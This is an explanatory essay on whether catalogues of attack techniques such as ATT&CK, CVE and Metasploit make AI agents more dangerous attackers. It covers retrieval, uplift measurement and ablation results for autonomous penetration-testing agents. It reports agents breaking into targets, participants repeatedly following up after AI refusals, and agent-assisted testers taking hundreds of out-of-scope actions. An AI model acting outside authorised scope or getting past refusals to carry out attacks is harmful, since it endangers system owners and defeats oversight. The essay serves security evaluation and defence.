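# Do catalogues of known attack techniques make AI-driven cyberattacks more dangerous, and who is responsible?

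## Attack catalogues and the AI agents that use them

An attack catalogue is a curated collection of known techniques for breaking into computer systems. Security professionals compile these catalogues so that defenders can recognise attacks and testers can try an organisation's defences before a criminal does. Some users are now AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose the next step. Access to a catalogue may make an agent a more dangerous attacker. If it does, the people who wrote or supplied the catalogue might bear some responsibility for the harm. Both claims are open to dispute, and both depend on what catalogues contain and how a model uses them.

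An observer who sees only a successful break-in cannot tell whether the AI agent needed a catalogue of attack techniques. For example, an agent working its way through a company's network might send a routine request to an unfamiliar server and get back a program's name and version number. It might then search a collection of security professionals' notes, find a page about a flaw in that version, and break in using the method on the page. The page may have supplied the one fact the agent lacked, or the model may have learned that fact in training and would have tried the same method a minute later without looking anything up.

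The flaw in this example is a vulnerability, a fault in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Public catalogues contain almost no zero-days, because software makers can read the catalogues too. Most entries concern flaws that have a fix, but attackers can still use such a flaw against owners who have not installed the fix.

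### Four kinds of catalogue

Catalogues differ in how much work they leave to the user, and classifications of attacker behaviour leave the most. The best known is ATT&CK, which the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, compiles from observed attacks. MITRE defines ATT&CK's layers on its *Get Started* page. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is the way of achieving it, a sub-technique is a more specific version, and a procedure is how a particular attacker carried it out. For example, stealing passwords is a tactic, and copying them out of a computer's memory is one way to do it. The main users are defenders, who use ATT&CK to write detection rules and use its vocabulary to compare reports about attackers. Teams that imitate attackers also plan with it.

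An ATT&CK entry describes a kind of behaviour, and the user has to work out how to produce it on a given machine. MITRE also warns that the collection covers only observed behaviour. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to classify malicious uses of models from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. They found that ATT&CK had no identifiers for an AI system that links the stages of an attack by itself and decides what to do next. MITRE now has an entry for one such operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*.

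Public records of single vulnerabilities are narrower and more exact. The main list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, which began in 1999. MITRE maintains it under the sponsorship of the Department of Homeland Security, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. Partner organisations, including software vendors and research groups, do most of the compiling by assigning identifiers and publishing records. The CVE Program counts over 400 of these partners in 40 countries. The list is intended for security staff, who need to be sure that two reports concern the same flaw.

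A CVE record has an identifier, a short description and references to fuller reports. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the description ideally names the product, the affected versions, the type of flaw and the access an attacker needs first. The list deliberately omits detailed technical information because it is meant to connect other databases, not replace them. In one of those, the National Vulnerability Database, NIST adds severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST now aims to do this only for flaws on the US government's list of flaws already exploited in real attacks, and for flaws in software that is critical or that federal agencies use. Advisories give more detail than CVE records. Those from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, describe the flaw, what an attacker would gain from it, the remedy and often the conditions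 the attacker must meet.

People have long asked whether the CVE Program's list helps attackers. In its FAQ, the program concedes that "any public discussion of vulnerability information may help a hacker" but maintains that the benefits outweigh the risk.

Handbooks and other written procedures also cover method. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) wrote the US government's general guide for organisations that test their own systems. They present it as an overview of the main techniques, with the benefits and limits of each, rather than a complete programme. The guide also has an administrative use, since its appendices include a template for rules of engagement, the limits that the parties set before a test starts (NIST, 2008).

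People who build attacking agents tend to choose more hands-on sources. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use language models to automate security testing. Of the sixteen systems whose sources it tabulates, six use HackTricks, a public repository of detailed instructions for attacking particular services. Several others use write-ups, which are practitioners' start-to-finish accounts of breaking into one practice target. Peng and colleagues credit detailed instructions with helping a model get single steps right, and write-ups with helping it link steps together. Neither kind of source covers the user's own target. Handbook instructions are written without knowledge of that target, so the user has to judge whether they fit and change them where they do not. A write-up gives exact details, but of a machine the user will probably never encounter.

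Collections of working exploits leave their users the least to do. The standard example is Metasploit, an open-source platform that the security company Rapid7 maintains with outside contributors. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* describes it as a platform for testers, built from modules. A module is a self-contained piece of code that does one job, such as exploiting one vulnerability or collecting information from a machine after a break-in. The user picks a module, points it at a target and fills in the settings. The commercial edition can also run exploits automatically against the flaws that a scan finds, without a language model. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) reports that the collection has about 4,500 modules. It includes only what people have contributed, and the user still has to decide which systems are worth attacking and what to do once inside.

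These collections are also linked. Rapid7 has begun to tag its modules with ATT&CK techniques, so a user can start from the abstract label for a technique and find code that performs it. Users can also go from a scanner's list of vulnerabilities to the matching modules. A classification that looks harmless may therefore lead to a working tool in one search, which makes it hard to judge the danger of any one catalogue in isolation.

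### Authorised attacks

Handbooks and exploit collections exist largely because some people attack computer systems with permission. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get past a system's security features. According to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry, taken from the 2008 guide, testers often launch real attacks on real systems with the same tools and techniques that actual attackers use. According to the same definition, most tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one. Human testers therefore routinely linked known flaws into larger attacks long before language models could.

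A red team has a wider role. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's defences, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, called the blue team.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program. Participants attack the program and prove success by producing the flag. Researchers often use CTF tasks to test AI agents because each task has one right answer and anyone can run it again. Peng and colleagues caution that these tasks measure command of particular techniques but are poor evidence of an agent's ability to plan a whole attack across a network.

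### The agent and its harness

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), to become an agent it needs, at minimum, tools to act with and memory that carries results from one call to the next. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the loop it can then run, in which the model reasons about the situation, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats. The harness is everything around this loop, including the tools, the memory, any reference material, the rules on what the agent may do, and the policies for when to retry or stop.

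Harnesses also restrain agents. *Cochise* (2026) describes a harness for penetration-testing research in which the agent runs outside the test network and can act only by sending commands to a separate machine inside it. The harness can log or refuse each command, and the agent cannot change its own settings or the record of its actions.

How much a harness adds to a model's ability is unsettled. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites a test in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one of fifty mobile-software tasks (2%) with one harness and six (12%) with another. *Finding the Right Fit* cites other work that found only small differences in success rates, but up to fortyfold differences in the amount of text a model processed per solved task. It also cites a finding that weaker models are more sensitive to their harness. This evidence comes mostly from ordinary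 software work and may not carry over to attacks, but it is a reason for caution in judging the effect of a catalogue, which is one component of a harness. If two agents differ in both their catalogues and other components, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### How known techniques reach a model

Known techniques can reach a model by four routes, and an agent may use all of them in the same attack.

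A model first acquires knowledge of attacks during training, from a very large body of text that probably includes much of what security professionals have published. Nobody has to supply this knowledge at the time of the attack, and cutting off access to a database does not remove it. However, Peng and colleagues explain that the knowledge stops where the collection of training data stopped, while new vulnerabilities and methods appear daily, and that models succeed less often against the newer ones.

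An operator can also put text, such as a checklist or a few pages of a handbook, directly into the model's instructions. The model then processes that text at every step, even when it is irrelevant. Space is limited, and extra text makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters. Some harnesses therefore list only each document's name and a short description, and load the full text when the model selects it.

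Retrieval means searching a collection during the task and adding the passages found to the model's input. It suits collections too large to fit in the instructions, and an operator can add a description of a newly discovered flaw without retraining the model. Three of the sixteen systems in the survey's table search the open web instead of a prepared collection. An agent with web access can find much of the same material by itself, which affects any estimate of what a catalogue adds.

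Ready-made tools supply knowledge as code, written by someone who understood the vulnerability. The model only needs to choose a tool and fill in a few settings. Peng and colleagues treat this choice as a kind of retrieval in which the tools are the knowledge base. In Metasploit, AI applications can now look up information and act on targets through the same connection. When Rapid7 released the connection in May 2026, it had eight functions, none of which could act on a target. By the end of July it had sixteen. Twelve of them only read information and are on by default. The other four can do such things as run a module or send input to a machine already under the user's control, and they stay off until an operator switches them on.

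### One search, from query to answer

In the case of the unfamiliar server, retrieval starts well before the attack. Whoever builds the harness splits the catalogue into passages, which are 750 words each in one system that Peng and colleagues describe. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

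When the agent has the program's name and version, it forms a query, and the same embedding model turns that into a vector as well. The search then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the passage vector *d*:

cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score is close to 1 when the two point the same way. The system keeps the few best passages, and in some designs another model rescores them and drops the weaker ones. The harness adds the remaining passages to the model's input, next to the record of the task so far. The model writes its next command, the harness runs it, and the server's response starts the next round.

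This can go wrong at several points. One is that the search may never happen. Some harnesses search the collection automatically before each action, but others offer retrieval as a tool and let the model decide when to use it. A model that has already settled on a mistaken guess about the server may continue without searching.

If the agent does search, it may get the wrong passage. Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to software versions, because two releases of a program can differ by a single digit and have nearly identical vectors, yet have entirely different flaws. Matching exact words avoids this problem, but it fails when the catalogue lists the product under another name or writes the version in another format. Some systems therefore combine the two methods. Retrieving more passages helps little, because the irrelevant ones compete for the model's attention, and Peng and colleagues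 found that mismatched passages easily sent agents after the wrong weakness. Experiments that remove the catalogue measure how often it helps on balance.

An agent given the right passage can still fail to produce a working attack. It has to recognise which parts apply, adapt them to the target's configuration and get the details of the command right. Peng and colleagues tested agents on exploiting a publicly recorded vulnerability, and in about 57% of runs the agents matched the target to the correct CVE entry but failed to build a working attack. A collection of tested exploits supplies much of what an agent needs to build the attack, unlike a list of vulnerabilities, which supplies almost none of it.

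## What "more dangerous" means and how to measure it

A catalogue can give an agent exactly what it needs for an attack and still make no difference, because the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine. Researchers use the word uplift for the increase in what an attacker can achieve because of one added resource, compared with what the attacker could have had anyway. For an attack catalogue, the formula is:

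uplift = P(success | model + catalogue) − P(success | model + whatever the attacker could get anyway)

P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given". The second term is the baseline.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions. RAND, a US research organisation, has counted any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the term to help for bad actors, and OpenAI to changes from one version of a model to the next. The word also suggests an improvement, although the true effect may be zero or negative. By the formula above, a catalogue that mostly sent an agent after the wrong vulnerability would have negative uplift.

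The formula also needs a definition of success, and the choice can reverse a result. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of a practice network. They paired participants with similar penetration-testing experience and let one person in each pair, chosen at random, use an AI coding agent. Participants earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they proved, depending on its severity. People with the agent averaged 66 points and people without it 27. The agent also made one run by itself and scored 76, above both averages, but it never got into any machine on the internal network, the part that outsiders cannot reach directly. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses there, as did three of the 20 without it.

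### What the attacker could have had anyway

The question of baselines came up earlier in the debate over releasing AI models openly. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. They found that most past studies had not clearly assessed it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism, that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already cheap and accessible.

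The simplest baseline for measuring a catalogue's effect is the model with no help. This baseline is easy to test, but it tends to exaggerate uplift because most real attackers have internet access.

Web search is a more realistic baseline but harder to define. In trials with human participants, a control group that may search the web probably gets some AI help too, because search engines now have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns about this. Tests of agents have a different complication, because many catalogues are on the web. Comparing an agent that can search with one that has the catalogue in its database measures the value of having the material sorted and readily available. Measuring what publication added would require a web without the catalogue. We therefore need different baselines to assess the person who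 loads a public catalogue into an agent and the professionals who wrote it. The same catalogue could show almost no uplift against one baseline and a lot against the other.

Attackers can also get a stronger model or pay for more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. If an evaluator lets the agent with the catalogue run for longer than the agent without it, some of the apparent uplift will come from the extra computing.

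Baselines go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. AISI calls it an inexact predictor, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Even so, a comparison with last year's best model is probably a poor guide to what an attacker can get today.

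Updating the baseline can hide a large change in absolute ability. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, trials of AI's effect on human performance. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises a little at a time and each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the success rates themselves as well as the difference between them.

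### A worked example

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each attack the same kind of target many times, and every attempt costs $20. The figures here are invented.

| What the attacker has | Attempts that succeed | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 10% | $200 |
| Weak model with web search | 30% | $67 |
| Weak model with catalogue | 40% | $50 |
| Strong model alone | 70% | $29 |
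| Strong model with catalogue | 75% | $27 |

The catalogue gives the weak model an uplift of 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points over no help, but only 40 − 30 = 10 points over web search, which an attacker with an internet connection already has. An attacker who could get the strong model would do 30 points worse with the weak model and the catalogue than with the strong model alone. For that attacker, the catalogue's relevant uplift is the 75 − 70 = 5 points it adds to the strong model. Even this may overstate the uplift, because the strong model's baseline did not include web search.

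The raw gains for the two models also give the interaction, the amount by which the catalogue's effect changes when the model improves:

interaction = (75 − 70) − (40 − 10) = 5 − 30 = −25 points

A negative interaction means that the catalogue substitutes for model ability, so an attacker who already has a good model gains less from it. A positive interaction would mean that the two work better together, for instance if only a capable model could understand the catalogue well enough to use it. A negative interaction can also arise because a strong model has less room to improve, since one that already succeeds 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points. That explains only part of the difference in this example, because the catalogue prevents a third of the weak model's failures (30 out of 90) but only a sixth of the strong model's (5 out of 30).

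Something similar seems to happen with harnesses, the software that supports a model during an attack. Booz Allen (2026), a US consulting firm, tested 18 models without harnesses, partly by having them attack a defended corporate network. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When the firm gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. A harness also contains much more than reference material, and measuring how its effect depends on the model would require a score for Mythos with the same harness. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model's unaided score shows how dangerous it is in practice.

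The cost column in the table is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The catalogue cuts the weak model's cost per success from $20 / 0.10 = $200 to $20 / 0.40 = $50. Web search would have cut it to about $67, so the catalogue saves about $17 compared with web search. Whether that saving matters depends on what a success is worth. An attacker who expects to extort $10,000 from each victim would go ahead at any of these prices. One who expects $60 would lose money using the weak model with web search, but make a small profit using it with the catalogue.

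Repeated attempts shrink the catalogue's advantage over web search. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who tries the same target ten times has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of succeeding at least once. That is 65% for the weak model alone, 97% with web search and 99% with the catalogue, so the catalogue's advantage over web search falls from 10 points to about 2. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. An agent may repeat the same mistake, and a defender may notice the first failure and block the rest. Where defenders are alert, the single-attempt rate is probably the better guide.

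### From success rates to harm

A success rate describes one attempt. Harm also depends on how many people attack, how often they do it and how much damage they cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these factors for a given type of attack:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

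Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 attackers with web search each try ten times a year, succeed 30% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success. They cause $15 million of harm a year. If a catalogue raises their success rate to 40% and changes nothing else, the harm rises to $20 million. If it also makes attacks easy enough to attract another 100 people, the harm rises to $40 million. The newcomers cause $20 million of that $25 million increase, and a test of success rates would not measure their contribution.

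Murray and colleagues measure the change in success rate as a ratio, dividing the probability of success with AI by the probability without it. A rise from 1% to 3% looks small as a difference of two percentage points, but the ratio shows that the number of victims triples if attackers keep trying at the same rate. Murray and colleagues also estimate how much AI increases the number of attacks and how much it helps attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. Attackers who finish sooner can move on to more targets, and their speed also leaves defenders less time to react.

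They divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one, so the probabilities multiply. This makes the hardest step important. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fourth has 20%, the whole attack has about a 15% chance. A catalogue entry that doubles the chance at the hard step doubles the total to 29%, while one that makes an easy step certain raises it only to 16%. A catalogue could therefore help at most stages of an attack but add very little to the chance of completing it.

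Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine attack scenarios, using attackers who got no real benefit from AI as the baseline. Nine security experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues present their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This makes a catalogue's danger hard to quantify, because the number of attackers may matter a great deal and is among the hardest factors to estimate.

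The formula also leaves out harm to systems that nobody meant to attack. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the agent took at least one action outside the authorised scope, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with the agent took 505 such actions in total and the other group took 8, though four participants accounted for 87% of the 505.

Catalogues can also reduce harm, because defenders read them too. In the example with 100 attackers, suppose defenders used the catalogue to fix so many flaws that attackers who had it succeeded only 25% of the time. The harm would be $12.5 million a year, less than the $15 million without the catalogue. Some evidence suggests that attack knowledge can speed up defensive work. PNNL, a US laboratory, used Claude with tools that researchers had prepared to reconstruct an attack. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated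 that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Faster reconstruction prevents break-ins only if someone then fixes the weaknesses it reveals.

### RAND's two studies

RAND published two studies in 2026, a month apart, that seem to contradict each other. Both concern how much AI helps people with little skill in attacking computer systems, though neither tested a catalogue of attack techniques. Together they show how quickly a baseline can change.

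AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that formed a complete operation. The AI group used chatbots running models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

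Aguirre and colleagues generally found no statistically significant increase in how often participants with access to AI completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

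A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect, especially in a sample this small. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and roughly 30% of them completed the easiest chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a real gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach significance. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates there could not distinguish a useless assistant from one that helped a lot but not enough for people to finish.

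Refusals probably also lowered the measured uplift. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The participants were also not real criminals. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers who study malicious attackers have to recruit stand-ins, whose motives and incentives differ. One of their interviewees said that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but much more after six months of practice.

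In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only a little, to get around hung processes.

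This was a demonstration with no control group. It shows that the agent could solve the challenges, but not how often it would succeed over many attempts. The targets had no defenders to detect or stop an intruder, and the test did not account for any help AI gives defenders. One model built on progress that another model had already made on a target, so its time and cost figures for that attack are too low for a fresh target.

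The second study used newer models, let the agent run commands itself instead of advising a person, and gave the person much less to do. The people may have caused much of the difficulty in the first study. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which poor prompts and missing context from the human players often limited results more than the models' reasoning did. Autonomous agents avoided this problem and came second overall. But human involvement sometimes helps. Yu and colleagues, using a different model, found that most people with an agent reached parts of the network that the agent could not reach alone. Their task was open-ended, while a capture-the-flag challenge has a definite goal, which probably suits an agent working by itself.

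The retest raises the baseline, meaning what an attacker could do without a catalogue, but the human trial still stands as a measure of what the chatbots of 2025 did for people with eight hours to work. In late 2025, an evaluator could reasonably have compared a novice with a catalogue and a chatbot to a novice with only the chatbot, and expected the second to fail at the harder challenges. By April 2026, the second novice could install a public agent and solve them all. With a baseline near 100%, even a very good catalogue would now show almost no uplift on these challenges, though it might still add a great deal against harder targets, such as networks with active defenders.

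The retest is also relevant to how much exploit collections help unskilled attackers, who used to depend on code that more skilled people had prepared. Sperisen and colleagues observe that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand. They think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. If they are right, the number of capable attackers could grow a great deal even if catalogues add little to each attempt. To measure how much a catalogue adds, researchers need tasks that an agent solves only some of the time without it, and they need to compare results with and without the catalogue while keeping everything else the same.

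## What happens when the catalogue is taken away

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures how the results change. For an attack catalogue, that change is the uplift the catalogue gives over a model with no help. Between September 2025 and June 2026, five research teams published experiments of roughly this kind, and their results conflict. Some agents scored higher without the catalogue, while others could no longer succeed against a fifth of the targets they attacked.

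### Six systems and their knowledge bases

Peng and colleagues compared the most systems: six open-source attack systems that come with a knowledge base, meaning a collection of exploits, sample inputs or notes for the agent to consult. Every system used the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, and attacked 22 capture-the-flag challenges on websites. Each system tried every challenge twice with its knowledge base and twice without, making 44 attempts each way. A flag earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130. The flag counts below are calculated from the points each system earned at each level of difficulty.

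| System | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Flags with | Flags without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |

Four scores rose after the removal and two fell, but the points exaggerate most of these changes. LuaN1aoAgent's gain of 7 points came from one more easy flag and one more hard one. H-Pentest's extra point came from losing an easy flag and gaining a medium one. Apart from Cruiser, no system's total changed by more than two flags in 44 attempts, and the same system sometimes found a flag on one run and missed it on the next. The results for those five systems are consistent with the knowledge base having no effect and hard to reconcile with it having helped a lot.

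One reason for the small effect is that the agents seldom looked anything up. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search in 22 of its 44 runs, and Cruiser did so in nine. Even in the run where LuaN1aoAgent searched most, searches made up only 1.8% of its tool calls. The ablation therefore measured the effect of offering a catalogue, whether or not the agents used it. Forcing them to search might change the result, but not necessarily for the better, because the passages they did retrieve often misled them.

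In one challenge, for example, the logs show two systems retrieving material on forging the tokens that a website uses to recognise logged-in users, but the weakness was elsewhere. CTFSOLVER soon gave up the idea and found the flag, while XBow-Competition pursued it for a long time. In another, the retrieved passages covered the right kind of flaw but not the obscure variant the agent faced. After its attempts failed, the agent wrongly concluded that the flaw must be of another kind. In a third challenge, XBow-Competition retrieved two kinds of relevant knowledge, tried the first without success and never went back to the second.

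Cruiser kept to the patterns of the sample passwords in its knowledge base and got stuck at the login page. Without the samples, it found the right username and password through its own tests. This probably explains much of the improvement. But luck may have contributed too, because if the knowledge base did harm only when Cruiser searched it, nearly all of the nine searches would have had to prevent it from capturing a flag to account for the seven it gained.

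CTFSOLVER automatically tries its stored exploits on every page it finds, rather than leaving the decision to the model. One challenge used a publicly recorded flaw in a common web server, and CTFSOLVER's collection had a working exploit for it. CTFSOLVER found the flag on both runs with the collection and on neither run without it. Those two missed flags account for all 4 points it lost without the collection.

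The other systems' results on this challenge show how much the stored exploit helped. Peng and colleagues ran 15 systems on it twice, including two plain coding agents. In 17 of these 30 runs, the 57% mentioned earlier, the agent named the right flaw and read files on the server but never tried to run commands there. In five runs, the agent didn't connect the server's version to the flaw. Eight runs succeeded, including both of CTFSOLVER's. The other six successes came from six different systems, each of which failed its other run.

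### Collections that helped

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits. The researchers built a store of verified attack knowledge, including standard exploit templates, and tested it on 70 web targets with published vulnerabilities. The agent had to name the vulnerability and then exploit it. If it named the wrong one, the researchers gave it the right identifier before the second stage so they could still test whether it could exploit the flaw.

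| System and model | Named without store | Named with store | Exploited without store | Exploited with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 61 | 43 | 57 |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 33 | 56 | 38 | 54 |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 59 | 39 | 54 |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 32 | 61 | 31 | 45 |

The agents exploited 44.3% to 61.4% of the targets without the store and 64.3% to 81.4% with it. The gain was always 14 to 16 targets, or 20 to 23 percentage points, and the number of vulnerabilities that agents named correctly rose even more. Liwei Yu and colleagues then ran five systems with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 of the targets. Success ranged from 48% to 66% without the store and from 62% to 90% with it. Hexstrike-AI gained the most, 12 targets, while NeuroSploit, whose strict rules limit how far it can vary a template, gained only four.

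The hints in this design probably made the store look less useful than it was. In the five-system test, agents without the store exploited 142 targets, but in 51 of those cases they had first failed to name the vulnerability and needed the researchers' hint, which a real attacker would not have. Agents with the store needed fewer hints, so the gap would probably have been wider without hints. However, the store seems to have covered the same vulnerabilities that the researchers tested. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent can use a catalogue that contains the right answer, which is close to the best case for a catalogue.

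In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a collection of ready-made exploits. Their system, TermiAgent, draws on 1,378 exploits from public code repositories, which a language model turned into self-contained tools with short manuals, and 1,077 from Metasploit. For the ablation, they used Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, against 230 targets. Each target had one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent had five tries at each target and succeeded if any try gave it a shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the machine.

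TermiAgent got into 118 of 230 targets with all its components and 83 without the repackaged exploits, a drop of about 15 percentage points. The Metasploit modules seem to have stayed available in both conditions. If so, the 35-target difference measures what the repackaged exploits add to a catalogue that every attacker can already download, which is a more demanding baseline than no help at all. The result is less certain than 230 targets would suggest, because they contain only 30 different vulnerabilities. Each appears about eight times, so exploits for five of them could account for the whole difference.

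In the same experiment, removing TermiAgent's memory method led to a loss of 79 targets, or 66.95%, more than twice the loss from removing the repackaged exploits. The memory method gives the model only the earlier findings that are relevant to its current line of attack. Without it, the model received the full history of the test at every step.

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) used a catalogue to correct the model's mistakes. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and attacked seven services on a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, ten times each. The model wrote the names of Metasploit modules from memory. The harness checked each name against a list of 3,253 real modules and replaced any name not on the list with the closest match. In the ablation runs, 16 of the models' 53 module calls named a module that does not exist, and the check repaired 10 of them.

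The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84.3%) with the check and in 50 (71.4%) without it. Chance could explain this 13-point difference, which has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, although the repaired calls show how the check could have helped. Memory again mattered more, as successes fell to 46 when Li and colleagues removed the agent's record of earlier commands and their outcomes, and to 38 when they removed both the record and the check.

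They also compared ways of looking up the correct name, using 78 invented ones. Retrieval, which compares meanings, repaired about 5%. The method they adopted compares spelling and repaired about 52%. It scores two names *x* and *y* by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits(*x*, *y*) / length of the longer name

For example, turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits, and "sitting" has seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57. The harness compares only the last part of each module's name, because the model usually gets the module's purpose roughly right even when it invents the rest of the name. Retrieval works poorly for module names, as it does for software versions, because only an exact name will work.

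### The same tools, delivered differently

A catalogue can also change the cost of an attack without changing its chance of success. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of attacking 20 targets, with three runs at each. The first was Claude Code by itself. The second added retrieval over descriptions of more than 14,000 security tools, including Metasploit modules and scanning templates. In the third, Claude Code kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. The fourth was CHECKMATE, the researchers' own system.

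CHECKMATE stores the same kinds of tools, along with the conditions for using each one and the results it produces. A planning algorithm tracks the information the agent has about the target and lists only the tools whose conditions this information satisfies. For example, an exploit for a particular program is listed only after a scan finds that program. The model picks from this list without having to start a search, and the list doesn't depend on similarity of meaning.

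All four methods got a shell at least once, so this comparison cannot show whether retrieval lets an agent break into more targets. Retrieval and the plan file saved some time and money, and CHECKMATE saved the most. In a separate test on 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CHECKMATE cost $0.68 per task on average and took under eight minutes, less than half of what Claude Code needed. In a consistency test, CHECKMATE succeeded on all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks.

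Wang and colleagues describe one target, an outdated messaging server, in detail. CHECKMATE confirmed the server's version, chose the matching exploit and got in with three steps. Claude Code took 26 steps, switching back and forth between approaches and never connecting the version to the best-known exploit for it. Because CHECKMATE combines a catalogue with a planner, it is unclear how much of the reduction in steps came from the catalogue.

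### Successes that did not happen

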